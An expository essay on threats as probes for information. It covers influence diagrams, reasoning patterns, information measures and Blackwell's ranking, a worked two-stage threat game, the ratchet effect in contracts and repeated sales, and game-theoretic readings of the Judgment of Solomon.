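# Threats as a source of information: what a target's response reveals, and how influence and information trade off

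## What a threat changes and what the response reveals

A threat is a declared intention to do something unwelcome to another party unless that party acts in a certain way. People usually ask whether a threat will work, but they can also ask what the threatener will learn from the reply, since people who want different things tend to answer the same threat differently. In this respect a threat resembles an experiment, except that the subject knows about it and can choose how to react.

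Schiller's *Is that a threat?*, a paper in the philosophy of language, describes two friends at a cinema who disagree about which film to see at eight o'clock. One, here called Anna, wants to see *La La Land*, and the other, here called Ben, wants to see *Moonlight*. Anna, the threatener, tells Ben, the target, that she will go home if he buys a ticket for *Moonlight*.

Suppose Anna does go home. She misses both films and the seat beside Ben stays empty. These are direct effects, meaning changes that the threat or its execution causes other than through the target's choices. But Ben may instead give up *Moonlight* and buy a ticket for *La La Land*, and that change in his choice is the threat's influence on him. For Schiller, the characteristic aim of threats is to alter the conditions under which the other person decides. Ben's response also tells Anna something about how much he minds watching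 a film alone, which she didn't know. Game theorists call this kind of hidden fact the target's type. He probably minds a good deal if he gives in, and probably doesn't if he goes to *Moonlight* anyway.

Ben's response is thus both the effect Anna wanted and her evidence about him. She sees the response but not whether her threat caused it, since Ben would have bought the same ticket if he had already decided to humour her. How much she learns about him depends on how other types of person would have responded in his place. His response reveals his type if each type would respond differently, in which case the types separate, but she learns nothing if they pool by all responding alike.

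Ben can also learn about Anna from the threat. Neither friend prefers going home, so he may suspect a bluff, and he may conclude that Anna cares more about getting her way than about the evening together. Schiller notes that a speaker who spells out her demand exposes how trivial the stakes are and may lose face. A vaguer "maybe I'll just go home" leaves her room to deny that she threatened anyone. What Anna can learn from Ben's response depends on how he understood the threat. If he refuses, either he does not mind sitting alone or he does not believe her, and Anna cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

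### Four reasons to care about a decision

An influence diagram represents these relations precisely by drawing a decision problem as a network of nodes and arrows. Howard and Matheson introduced the idea in 1984 for a single decision-maker, and Koller and Milch extended it to several in 2001. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) describes a version with ovals for chance events, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for the players' payoffs. An arrow into an oval or a diamond shows what that event or payoff depends on, while an arrow into a rectangle shows what the player knows when she decides.

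In the cinema example, Anna's threat and Ben's purchase are rectangles, with an arrow from the threat to the purchase because Ben hears the threat before he buys. Ben's type is an oval with an arrow to his purchase but none to Anna's threat, because she doesn't know his type when she makes it. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) also uses a missing arrow to show that an algorithm must act without knowing whether a worker is naturally hard-working or lazy. If Anna has a later decision to make, such as whether to press Ben about a holiday, an arrow runs to it from his purchase because she can learn from what he did.

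Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, used such diagrams to find four reasons an agent would care about a decision, which they call reasoning patterns: direct effect, manipulation, signalling, and revealing or denying information. A board game from Antos and Pfeffer, in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games*, contains all four. A player called the principal holds coloured chips and may give some to a second player, the agent, who spends chips to move across a board towards a goal. The principal loses 50 points for each chip he gives away and earns 65 points for every square nearer the goal the agent finishes. The agent is either a goal-lover, who wants to reach the goal, or a chip-lover, who wants to keep her chips. The two types are equally likely, and the principal does not know which one she is.

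The simplest pattern is direct effect, where the result of an act doesn't depend on another player's decision. For example, the principal loses 50 points per chip whatever the agent does next. Manipulation, which here doesn't imply deceit, works through another player's interests. Extra chips make it possible and attractive for a goal-lover to move further, and the principal gains when she does. A threat is also manipulation in this sense, but it uses a penalty instead of a gift. Anna's threat makes *Moonlight* less attractive to Ben.

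In signalling, one player knows something another would like to know and acts so that the other can infer it. For example, a goal-lover has reason to move as close to the goal as she can, because a principal who recognises her as one will be more generous in later rounds. What Ben infers about Anna from her threat also counts as signalling.

In the revealing or denying pattern, a player controls how clearly someone else sees a fact, but need not know the fact himself. For example, a house seller who has never inspected his cellar can still decide whether to let the buyer's surveyor into it. Control over information can steer a choice as surely as control over payoffs. In a small game in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player goes left or right, depending on which has the better guaranteed payoff. She goes right if her opponent reveals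 nothing, and he gets 2. He can get 3 by revealing information that raises her guaranteed payoff on the left, because she then goes left.

Pfeffer and Gal claim that the list is complete, meaning that at least one of the four patterns holds whenever an agent's options differ in expected payoff. They assume that all players use "well-distinguishing" strategies, in which nobody varies her behaviour with information that makes no difference to her payoff.

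*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an example of what the condition excludes. One player sees a card that is High, Medium or Low and tells a second player what it is, truthfully or not. The second player then tries to guess the card. The first player earns most when she guesses High, whatever the card is, so the card is irrelevant to him. Under the condition, he ignores the card and she ignores what he says. Yet there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) in which he always says High and she always believes him. She is right one time in three, which is as good as any guess, while he earns $10 instead of between $5 and $6. The condition removes that equilibrium, though it always leaves at least one equilibrium in the game. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extends the completeness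 result to games in which the players hold private information, as they do in most threats.

The converse result is weaker. Pfeffer and Gal show only that if a pattern is present in the diagram, some choice of payoffs and probabilities makes the agent care. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, built an algorithm that finds the patterns from the arrows alone. They note that a signalling pattern can be present even when the sender's best action is the same whatever she knows, in which case the receiver should infer nothing from it. So a diagram can show that Anna might learn from Ben's purchase, but whether his types separate or pool depends on the payoffs and probabilities.

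### The threat as a probe

A threat made in order to learn is a form of exploration, which Antos and Pfeffer place under revealing or denying, though the fit is not obvious. Such a threat is not signalling, because the threatener does not know the target's type and so cannot pass it on. Antos and Pfeffer treat exploration as the special case in which the player who controls the information and the player who receives it are the same person at different times. In their phrase, the principal "reveals the agent's type to himself in the future". An act chosen at least partly for this reason is a probe. A single act can fall under three of the four patterns at once, with a different value under each. A gift of chips, for example, can reveal the agent's type, have a direct effect and manipulate the agent.

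A simplified version of the chip game shows how those values add up. The agent has no chips, the principal can give her one in each round, and that chip buys exactly one step. A goal-lover will spend the chip, while a chip-lover will keep it. By giving it, the principal loses 50 points and has a half chance of gaining 65, for an expected loss of 17.5. If he considered only direct effect and manipulation, he should give nothing. But the agent's reaction reveals her type, and in the experiment each round had a 90% chance of leading to another with the same partner, for an average of nine further rounds. In each of those, he can gain a net 15 points by giving a chip to a goal-lover, or refuse a chip-lover. The information is therefore worth an expected 67.5 points (half of 9 × 15), so giving the first chip leaves him 50 points ahead on average.

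People may need help to see this. Antos and Pfeffer had 18 subjects play the full game for money. Half had access to computed advice that listed the expected points from each applicable pattern, including exploration, and they scored 37% higher than the others. The sample is small, and because those subjects received all the figures together, the result does not show how much the exploration figure contributed.

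An offer or threat can be so strong that the response reveals little about the person who receives it. Antos and Pfeffer describe a two-stage game in which a principal offers a price for a task and an agent, of a good or bad type, chooses how hard to work. If the first offer is too high, it may be best for both types to work hard, so their performance reveals little. A moderate offer risks worse performance but reveals more about the agent's type, which the principal can use in the second stage. Similarly, if Anna threatened to end the friendship, Ben would buy the ticket for *La La Land* almost regardless of what he is like, so she would get her film but learn little about him.

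The problem can also arise with only one player. *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook chapter on decision networks, describes someone who must decide whether to call for help about a possible fire and can first check for smoke. The best policy is worth −22.6. If this person can also make or prevent the smoke, but can't see the fire, the best achievable value falls to −23.2, because smoke controlled blindly is no longer a sign of fire. Similarly, an irresistible threat controls the target's response, so the response is no longer informative.

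### Bits and usefulness

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a type has possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

which comes to one bit for two equally likely types and zero when the type is certain. The information gain of an observation is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. If Ben is equally likely to be companionable or independent, and only the companionable Ben gives in, his response carries one bit. If both give in, it carries none.

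The value of information, by contrast, is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by seeing the observation before she chooses. In an example from *The Value of Information and Control*, a person deciding whether to take an umbrella expects 77 units of utility with an ordinary forecast and 91 with perfect knowledge of the weather, so perfect knowledge is worth 14 units. The value is never negative for someone deciding alone, because she can ignore what she sees, but it can be negative against other players who know that she is looking. It is zero whenever her best choice would be the same whatever she saw.

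Two threats can yield the same number of bits about a target even when only one of them is useful to the person making it. Suppose that Anna will later decide whether to press Ben about a holiday, and that Ben does not think that far ahead when he buys his ticket. He is equally likely to be companionable or independent. Pressing him gains her 10 if he is companionable and loses her 30 in a quarrel if he is independent. If she makes an explicit threat, every companionable Ben gives in, and so does half of the independent ones. If she only hints, half of the companionable ones give in and none of the independent ones do. Ben's response carries 0.31 bits about his type in either case. After the explicit threat, a Ben who gives in is companionable with probability two thirds, which is too low to risk the quarrel, so Anna does not press him whether he gives in or refuses. After a hint, a Ben who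 gives in is certainly companionable, so she can press him safely, and the hint is worth 2.5. A bolder Anna, who stands to gain 30 and lose only 10, would press by default. For her the hint is worthless, because she would press Ben even if he refused. The explicit threat is worth 2.5, because only an independent Ben refuses it, and she can then avoid pressing him.

| Threat | Who gives in | Information gain | Value if pressing brings +10 or −30 | Value if pressing brings +30 or −10 |
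|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irresistible | Both types | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Explicit | All companionable, half of independent | 0.31 bits | 0 | 2.5 |
| Hint | Half of companionable, no independent | 0.31 bits | 2.5 | 0 |
| Perfectly telling | Only companionable | 1 bit | 5 | 5 |

The statistician David Blackwell developed a notion of "more informative" that does not depend on the stakes. Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) counts one experiment as more informative than another if any risk attainable with the other is also attainable with it, whatever the decision problem, so that every decision-maker would do at least as well with it. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives two equivalent conditions. The first is that adding random noise to the better observation could produce the worse one (known as garbling). The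 second is that the better observation lowers expected uncertainty at least as much on every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy is one such measure, so an observation that is more informative in Blackwell's sense never carries fewer bits, but carrying more bits is not enough to make an observation more informative in that sense, because it must also do at least as well on every other concave measure.

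By this standard, the perfectly telling threat is the best of the four in the table and the irresistible threat is the worst. The explicit threat and the hint cannot be ranked, because one Anna might prefer the first and another the second. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that with just two types, the comparison comes down to two kinds of error. If Anna takes giving in as a sign that Ben is companionable, then with the explicit threat she never misjudges a companionable Ben but misjudges half of the independent ones. The hint has the opposite fault. The harsher threat and the milder one are therefore good at identifying different types, and neither is the better test overall.

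Such gaps are common in Blackwell's ranking, and economists have looked for rankings with fewer of them. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) proposes one for a decision-maker who sees the whole distribution of signals and judges each option by its worst case. In the cinema example, it ranks the explicit threat and the hint equally, because someone who tried either one on thousands of people in Ben's position and counted those who gave in could work out exactly what proportion were companionable. Anna can't do this with a single reply from one friend.

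### When the response is the better evidence

Whether the response is more informative than the direct effect depends on whether the direct effect varies with the target's type. Suppose it does not. If Anna goes home, the seat beside Ben is empty whether he hates solitude or enjoys it, so she learns nothing about him from seeing it. In Blackwell's terms, the direct effect is a garbling of any response, because she could simulate it by tossing coins without watching Ben at all. The response is therefore at least as informative for every purpose. It is not always more informative, since every type gives in to an irresistible threat, and then neither the response nor the direct effect reveals the target's type.

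A direct effect of this kind can still help Anna interpret the response. Whether the foyer was too noisy for Ben to hear her has nothing to do with his type, but if she knows he heard, his purchase of a *Moonlight* ticket is stronger evidence about his type. The argument also assumes that the threat does not change Ben's type. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, call a variable unresponsive to a decision if the decision cannot change its value, as a patient's genotype is unresponsive to the choice of an ordinary drug but not to gene therapy. If the threat makes Ben care less for Anna's company, his response is evidence about his type after the threat, and only indirectly about his type before it.

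Where the threat's direct effect does depend on the target's type, neither that effect nor the target's choice is always more informative. Ben's face may fall involuntarily when he hears the threat. If only a companionable Ben's face falls, and the threat is strong enough to make both types buy the ticket, his expression carries a full bit of information about his type and his purchase carries none. If instead his face falls for 60% of companionable Bens and 40% of independent ones, and only the companionable ones give in, the purchase carries the full bit and the expression about 0.03. In other cases, the expression is better at exposing one type and the purchase at exposing the other, so which is better evidence depends on which mistake would be worse for Anna. And if Ben does think ahead to the holiday, he can choose his ticket with that in mind, while his face is harder to control.

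## A threat game in two stages, worked with numbers

The trade-off between how often a threat succeeds and how much the response reveals is easiest to calculate when the target has a breaking point, the smallest penalty that will make him concede. Suppose the threatener knows only that this point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she threatens a penalty of size t, he concedes if his breaking point is t or lower, so the threat succeeds with probability t.

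Because the breaking point fully determines the response, the information gain is simply her uncertainty about the response before she sees it:

I(t) = −t log₂ t − (1 − t) log₂ (1 − t).

A threat of 0.5 succeeds half the time and gives 1 bit, since she learns from the response which half of the range contains the breaking point. A threat of 0.9 succeeds nine times in ten but gives only 0.47 bits on average. A refusal would give 3.3 bits, because it would place the breaking point in the top tenth of the range, but she will usually see a concession, which only rules out that tenth. A threat of 1 always succeeds, so the response gives no information.

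The trade-off exists only above the midpoint. A threat of 0.1 also yields 0.47 bits, but it fails nine times in ten, so a threat of 0.5 is both more informative and more likely to succeed. For any smooth spread of breaking points, not just a uniform one, the response is most informative when half of all possible targets would concede. Strengthening the threat beyond that point makes it more likely to succeed but makes the response less informative.

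A threatener with several attempts could try 0.5 first, then 0.25 after a concession or 0.75 after a refusal, and so on. Ten such threats would locate the breaking point to within a thousandth. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, consider the same method, called binary search, for a seller who wants to learn the most that a regular buyer will pay. Each price is an ultimatum, since the buyer must pay it or go without. The search works well on a truthful buyer, but one who knows the method can refuse a price she would be willing to pay, and a single false refusal can bring the price below half of what the good is worth to her.

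### A threat followed by a larger demand

Whether a target has reason to mislead the threatener depends on how she will use his response, as an invented two-stage game illustrates. The target is either soft or firm, with equal probability, and only he knows which. In the first stage, the threatener demands a small concession and announces that she will inflict a harm h if he refuses. A soft target loses 2 by conceding, and a firm target loses 12. She loses 0.5 by making the threat and gains 2 if he concedes. In the second stage, she may press a larger demand, which gains her 6 if he is soft and loses her 10 if he is firm. If she doesn't press it, neither gains or loses anything further.

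The game makes the strong assumption that she has committed herself to inflicting the harm. It also assumes that inflicting it takes nothing from her payoff beyond the initial 0.5. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019), in *Threats*, note that game theorists typically treat a threat as non-credible if carrying it out would hurt the threatener too much. A target who reasoned this way would defy her whatever she announced. Their own experiment, with 294 participants, suggests that anger can partly substitute for commitment. Players who could threaten a greedy partner were more willing to punish him afterwards at their own expense. But they also cite an earlier experiment in which participants carried out only one of the five threats they were due to carry out.

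Suppose first that the target ignores the second stage, so he concedes whenever the harm exceeds what he would lose by conceding. With h = 3, a soft target concedes and a firm one defies. The threatener has a one-half chance of gaining 2, so her expected gain is 0.5 after subtracting what she loses by threatening. She also learns his type, so she can then press him if he is soft and leave him alone if he is firm, which is worth another 3 on average. Her expected total is 3.5.

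With h = 14, both types concede. She is 1.5 ahead after the first stage but has learnt nothing about the target. Pressing him in the second stage would lose her 2 on average (half of 6 minus half of 10), so she stops with a total of 1.5.

Without a second stage, the harsher threat would be better, with a payoff of 1.5 points compared with 0.5 for the milder one. By choosing the milder threat, she therefore gives up 1 point in concessions and gains information worth 3 points.

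### A target who looks ahead

Now suppose the target thinks about the second stage before he answers. If she presses a soft target, he loses 6. A firm target loses nothing, because he resists successfully.

With h = 3, a soft target who concedes reveals that he is soft, since no firm target would accept a loss of 12 to avoid a harm of 3. The threatener will then press him, so he loses 8 in all by conceding, instead of the 2 he would lose if the game ended there. He loses only 3 by defying, so he defies. The firm target also defies, so the two types pool. The threatener has lost 0.5 and gained neither a concession nor any information.

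To separate the types again, she needs a harm greater than 8, so that a soft target would rather concede, but less than 12, so that a firm target still defies. With h = 10, her expected total returns to 3.5. The table gives this total for each case.

| Harm threatened | No second stage | Target ignores the second stage | Target looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
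| 14 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the threatener does worst when she has a second stage and the target knows it. She would do better if she could not make a larger demand later, because a soft target would then have no reason to hide that it is soft.

In the last two rows, a soft target who looks ahead loses 8 in all when h = 10 but only 2 when h = 14, so he would prefer the harsher threat. The harsher threat makes the firm target concede too, so a concession no longer shows that the target is soft, and the threatener doesn't dare to press.

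The gap between 8 and 12 exists only because a firm target loses so much more by conceding than a soft one does. In general, the types can separate only if the difference between their losses from conceding (here 12 − 2 = 10) is greater than the soft target's later loss (here 6). Suppose the firm target lost only 7 by conceding. Both types would then defy any harm below 7 and concede to any harm above it. The threatener could choose a threat that always failed or one that always succeeded, but she could not learn which type she faced from any threat of this kind.

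Real targets sometimes recognise a probe. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes how Soviet negotiators tried in 1939 to discover how much territory Finland would surrender under threat of war. At one stage they kept pointing to a map and asking whether the Finns would perhaps give up "this island". The Finns realised why they were being asked and refused to answer. Answering would not in itself have harmed them, but it would have helped the Soviets choose their next demand. A target can also hide information without being defiant. The impostor in the judgment of Solomon could have done so by giving the same answer as the true mother.

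### The ratchet effect

Economists call this kind of concealment the ratchet effect, because targets rise after a good performance, as a ratchet turns in only one direction. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (a 1983 report, published as a journal article in 1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole study a planner who pays a factory for its output without knowing how productive it is. The planner revises the payment scheme after seeing the factory's output, so its managers produce less than they could to avoid harder terms later. The same thing can happen in an office, where a typist who works fast is soon given too much to type. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole say their analysis started from an analogy with governments that bargain repeatedly and want to seem tough.

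Their model has two periods and two types of factory, productive and unproductive. The planner offers a bonus for each unit of output, observes how much the factory produces, and then sets new terms. If he concludes that the factory is productive, he sets terms that leave it no profit. If he thinks it might be unproductive, he has to offer easier terms to keep it running, and a productive factory would make money on them. So the managers of a productive factory have a reason to imitate an unproductive one.

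The managers of the unproductive factory are in the same position as the firm target. They make no profit in the second period whatever the planner believes, so they do what is best for them in the first. The managers of the productive factory compare the profit they would lose now by underproducing with the profit they would protect later. The soft target makes the same kind of comparison. If he suffers the harm instead of making the concession, he loses h − 2 now and protects 6 later, so he hides whenever h − 2 is less than 6.

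A factory usually loses more by underproducing when the bonus is higher, just as a target loses more by defying when h is higher. Freixas and colleagues show that where this holds, the planner's best first bonus is at least as high as it would be if there were only one period. He may therefore pay more than the output alone would justify to learn the factory's type. Sometimes his best policy is to set terms under which an unproductive factory produces nothing, even though he would want it to operate if there were only one period. This makes the managers of a productive factory less tempted to imitate an unproductive one.

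In another, intermediate outcome, a productive factory's managers hide only some of the time. The threat game has no such outcome when the types are equally likely, but it has one when 80% of targets are soft. The threatener presses whenever she is more than 62.5% sure that the target is soft, so without further information she would press every target and gain 2.8 on average.

Suppose she again threatens h = 3 and the target looks ahead. If every soft target defied her, she would learn nothing from defiance and would press everyone. A soft target would then lose 9 by defying (the harm of 3 and the later loss of 6) but only 8 by conceding, so he would do better to concede. But if every soft target conceded, she would take defiance as proof of firmness, and a soft target could defy her and lose only 3. In equilibrium, a soft target concedes with probability 7/12, and she presses a target who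 has defied her with probability 5/6.

The response now gives her 0.21 bits of information about whether he is soft, but her average gain from the second stage is still 2.8. If he concedes, she is certain that he is soft and presses him, as she would have done anyway. If he defies, she is exactly 62.5% sure that he is soft, which makes pressing and not pressing equally good. The threat leaves her 0.43 better off, all of it from the concessions themselves.

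Full separation is harder with many types. If two targets' costs of conceding are almost equal, the difference is smaller than what either stands to lose later, so the threatener can't count on telling them apart. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) studied a two-period contract with an agent whose ability can lie anywhere within a range. They found much pooling and proved that no first-period scheme makes every type reveal itself. The clean separation at h = 10 therefore depends partly on having only two types.

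### The cost of learning from a buyer

A pricing example shows how much it matters whether the target looks ahead. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) considers a seller who offers a good to the same buyer in each of two periods. The buyer's value for the good is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If he thinks only about the current price, the seller can start at 4/7, keep that price if he buys and halve it if he refuses. Her expected total revenue is then 0.571, compared with 0.5 if she charges 0.5 in both periods. If he looks ahead, he refuses some prices that he would be willing to pay, and her revenue falls to 0.45. She would then earn more if she could commit to charging 0.5 in both periods, whatever he does in the first.

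Patel and colleagues found that when more than about 63% of buyers look ahead, replacing a few of them with naive buyers lowers the seller's revenue. Naive buyers who refuse do place a low value on the good, so their presence makes refusals more believable and lets buyers who look ahead bluff more effectively.

With more periods, the buyer has more to gain from hiding. In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014), a seller offers the same buyer a fresh fish every day. Earlier work had shown that if she can't commit to future prices, she charges the lowest possible price on all but the last few days. If the buyer's value is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, her total revenue is almost the same whether the game lasts a month or a year. If she could commit to a fixed price of 0.5, it would grow by a quarter of a unit every day.

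This collapse may be less general than it seems. Patel and colleagues also studied an unlimited series of sales in which later gains count somewhat less than earlier ones. They found that the equilibrium without any learning disappears if some share of buyers, however small, is naive. In some other equilibria, the seller learns a good deal and earns a substantial fraction of what she could earn with full commitment. But their revenue guarantee covers only equilibria with certain properties, and it does not establish that the players will reach one.

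### Promising not to use the answer

A soft target hides his type because he expects the threatener to exploit what she learns, so she might promise not to. If she could bind herself never to press, a soft target would concede at h = 3, and she would gain 0.5 instead of losing 0.5. She would also learn his type, but her promise would stop her from using that information.

She does better with a partial promise, in which she commits to pressing only some of those who concede, chosen at random. With h = 5, a soft target will still concede if the chance that she presses him is just under one half, because his expected cost is then just under 5. Her total is almost 2, more than she gets from the irresistible threat. To press more often, she has to threaten greater harm, and at h = 8 she no longer needs to promise anything.

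The fish seller can similarly promise never to raise the price after a purchase. Devanur and colleagues calculate that her revenue over n days is then roughly the square root of n/2. Over 200 days she earns about 10 units, compared with 50 if she could commit fully to a fixed price. They point out that telephone and internet companies make such a promise when they sell annual contracts.

The threatener could also pay the target for revealing himself. In *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010), a state that yields to a threat damages its reputation, and a challenger who recognises this can compensate the state with a side payment or a smaller demand. In the threat game with h = 3, a payment of slightly more than 5 would persuade a soft target to concede and accept the pressing that follows. A firm target would still defy, since he would lose about 7 by conceding, even after the payment. The threatener's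 total would be about 1.

All of these arrangements require the target to believe her. Freixas and colleagues observe that a planner would always commit himself if he could, because he could at least commit to what he was going to do anyway. But he can change the scheme whenever he likes, his successor may not feel bound by it, and new information may give him a reason to revise it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the power that makes a state's threat credible also makes the accompanying assurance less credible. They cite Thomas Schelling's remark that someone who demands that an opponent move back a mile will find it hard to show that he won't demand a second mile.

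A threatener who faces many targets has a better reason to keep her word. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), if a principal breaks her promises to agents who have revealed their types, later agents reveal nothing. The fear of losing this information restrains her, so agents are more willing to reveal their types. A threatener with a single target and a single larger demand has nothing comparable to lose.

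With Mohri and Muñoz Medina's remedy, by contrast, the buyer does not have to trust the seller to show restraint. After each refusal, the seller repeats the same price for several rounds before lowering it. A buyer who refuses falsely goes without the good during those rounds, and if she cares less about later rounds than earlier ones, the eventual discount may not be worth the wait. Like raising h in the threat game, this makes hiding less attractive without restricting how the information is used.

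### How far the results depend on the numbers

An irresistible threat reveals nothing about the target, whatever the payoffs. With other numbers, the soft target would still have a reason to hide as long as the loss he avoids later is greater than the extra loss from defying now. But if he gave the later loss less than a sixth of its full weight, he would concede at h = 3 even though he foresaw what would follow.

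The ranking of the threats is much more sensitive to the payoffs. With a target who ignores the second stage, h = 3 is better than h = 14 only because the larger demand is worth more to the threatener than the small concession. If pressing a soft target gained her 1 instead of 6, the milder threat would bring in a total of 1 and the harsher one 1.5. The ranking also depends on how much she loses by pressing a firm target. If she lost 1 instead of 10, she would press everyone after the harsher threat and make 4, against 3.5 with the milder one. She would still learn the target's type from the milder threat, but the information would be less valuable to her.

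The result could also change if inflicting harm reduced the threatener's own payoff. She never has to carry out a threat that everyone obeys, but if her threat separates the types, she has to carry it out against every firm target. Against a target who looks ahead, the harm must also be greater than 8. If each unit of harm took more than half a point from her payoff, she would lose more by carrying out the separating threat than she would gain from the information. She would then do better to make the irresistible threat and learn nothing about the target.

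The example also assumes that the target understands the threat and the demand exactly. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, describes a game in which one party claims part of a surplus and the other sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or rejecting it. In every equilibrium the responder rejects some claims, even though the players know each other's preferences, because a responder who always accepted would invite larger claims. So a refusal in such a game is not evidence of hidden firmness. Even simple mishearing would weaken the evidence in the threat game. If one soft target in five failed to hear the threat at h = 10 and so did not concede, the response would carry 0.61 bits instead of 1, and the threatener's total would fall from 3.5 to 2.7. She could still be sure that anyone who conceded was soft, but one in six of those who did not concede would also be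 soft.

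## The Judgment of Solomon

In the judgment of Solomon, the king makes a threat only to see the response. In the First Book of Kings, two women who share a house give birth within three days of each other, with nobody else present. One of the babies dies in the night, and each woman tells King Solomon that the surviving boy is hers. The king sends for a sword and orders the boy cut in two, with half for each woman. One woman begs the king to spare the boy and give him to her rival. In the King James translation, the other says, "Let it be neither mine nor thine, but divide it." Solomon awards the boy to the woman who pleaded.

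Carrying out the order would have defeated its purpose, because Solomon wanted to find the mother so he could give her a living child. The boy's death would also have revealed nothing, since he would have died whichever woman was his mother. The threat was therefore useful only because of how the women responded. If Solomon initially thought both women were equally likely to be the mother, their responses gave him one bit of information and raised his chance of judging correctly from 50% to 100%.

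### Why the two women answered differently

The mother most wants to keep the boy, but she would rather see him alive with her rival than dead. An impostor with similar feelings about the boy would have pleaded too, so the test could work only if the impostor had some reason to answer differently.

The impostor may have gone along with the order to please the king. In EconPort's *Why is King Solomon considered to have possessed divine wisdom*, a teaching page based on Brams's book *Biblical Games*, both women care about the boy and the king's favour, but the mother cares more about the boy and the impostor more about the favour. The boy is safe if both women oppose the order, dies if neither does, and may or may not survive if only one does. The mother's opposition always improves his chances, so she should oppose the order whatever the impostor does. The impostor expects to win favour by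 going along, so she should do that whatever the mother does.

Guha (2014), in *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem*, attributes the impostor's answer to malice, meaning that she enjoyed depriving her rival. The order of the speeches supports this reading. The mother had just offered to give up the boy, so the impostor could have agreed and taken him home. She asked for his death instead, which suggests that she did not want a child and had claimed him only to keep him from the other woman. On this reading, her response directly revealed malice, and Solomon inferred from it which woman was the mother.

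That inference depends on the mother bearing no comparable malice and on the impostor not considering how the king would use her answer. Friedman, in *Tactics To Reveal Truth*, considers the test a poor one because it relies on the second condition. If the impostor had realised what Solomon was doing, she could have pleaded just as the mother did. The two would have pooled, like the soft and firm targets when the soft one looks ahead, and Solomon would have had to choose between them at random. The impostor would then have had an even chance of getting the boy, whereas accepting the division guaranteed that she would lose him.

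The test is no more reliable if the impostor acts out of malice. A malicious impostor who foresaw the verdict would know that if she accepted the division, her rival would get the boy alive, the outcome she had come to court to prevent. Pleading would give her an even chance of preventing it. She might then have to raise a child she didn't want, but she had accepted that possibility when she claimed him.

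Guha adds that Solomon did not keep his word. He ordered the boy divided, then gave him whole to the woman who had given up her claim. The same threat could hardly have worked again, because all Israel heard of the judgment, according to the next verse, and any later impostor would have known which answer the king rewarded.

### Threatening the claimants instead

Economists have since looked for rules that Solomon could have announced in advance and then followed. Such a set of rules, which they call a mechanism, specifies what each claimant may say and what happens after every combination of statements. The aim is to give the child to the mother without making her pay for him.

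Guha proposes a simple mechanism for the case where the impostor is malicious. The two women simultaneously say "mine" or "hers". If only one says "mine", she gets the child. If both say "hers", the king keeps the child. If both say "mine", the king keeps the child and executes both women, though a fine is enough if he knows an upper limit on the impostor's malice.

Suppose the impostor values depriving the mother at 130 and the child himself at nothing, and the fine is 150. If the mother says "mine", the impostor loses 20 by saying "mine" too (130 minus 150) and loses nothing by saying "hers". If the mother says "hers", the impostor gets 130 with either answer, because the mother goes without the child whether the impostor takes him or the king keeps him. The impostor therefore never does better by saying "mine". The mother can work this out, so she says "mine" and gets the child without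 paying anything.

Here the king threatens the women rather than the child, and the threat works even if the impostor understands it. But the mother must know that her rival is malicious and does not want the child. If the impostor also values the child somewhat, the king can pay each woman a sum when both say "hers". The sum must be more than the child is worth to the impostor but less than the child is worth to the mother, so the king needs to know more about how much each woman values the child.

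The malice reading also means that an auction could give the child to the wrong woman. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what winning is worth to her. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the mother and 130 to the impostor, who does not want the child and bids out of malice. The impostor then wins and pays 100.

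### Glazer and Ma's mechanism

Most economists who have written about the problem assume a less disturbing impostor, who wants the child but values him less than the mother does. Glazer and Ma started this literature in 1989. *Splitting the Baby in Two* (Ponti, 2000) describes their mechanism for the case where the king knows the two valuations but not which woman has which.

Suppose the child is worth 100 to the mother and 40 to the impostor. Solomon sets a price between these, say 70, and a small fine of 5. He then asks the women to speak in turn. If the first says "hers", the second gets the child. If the first says "mine", the second can either agree, which gives the first the child, or challenge by also saying "mine". If she challenges, she must buy the child for 70 and the first woman pays the fine.

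| What they say | Payoffs if the mother speaks first | Payoffs if the impostor speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| First says "hers" | Mother 0, impostor 40 | Mother 100, impostor 0 |
| First says "mine", second says "hers" | Mother 100, impostor 0 | Mother 0, impostor 40 |
| Both say "mine" | Mother −5, impostor −30 | Mother 30, impostor −5 |

If the mother speaks first and claims the child, the impostor would lose 30 by challenging, because she would pay 70 for something worth 40 to her. So she says "hers", and the mother keeps the child without paying. If the impostor speaks first, she knows that the mother would challenge a false claim, since the mother would still be 30 better off after paying. The impostor would then lose 5, so she gives up the child to the mother at once, and again nobody pays.

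The king never has to collect the price or the fine, but they make the two types respond differently. The price works like the harm of 10 in the two-stage game, which was enough to move a soft target but not a firm one.

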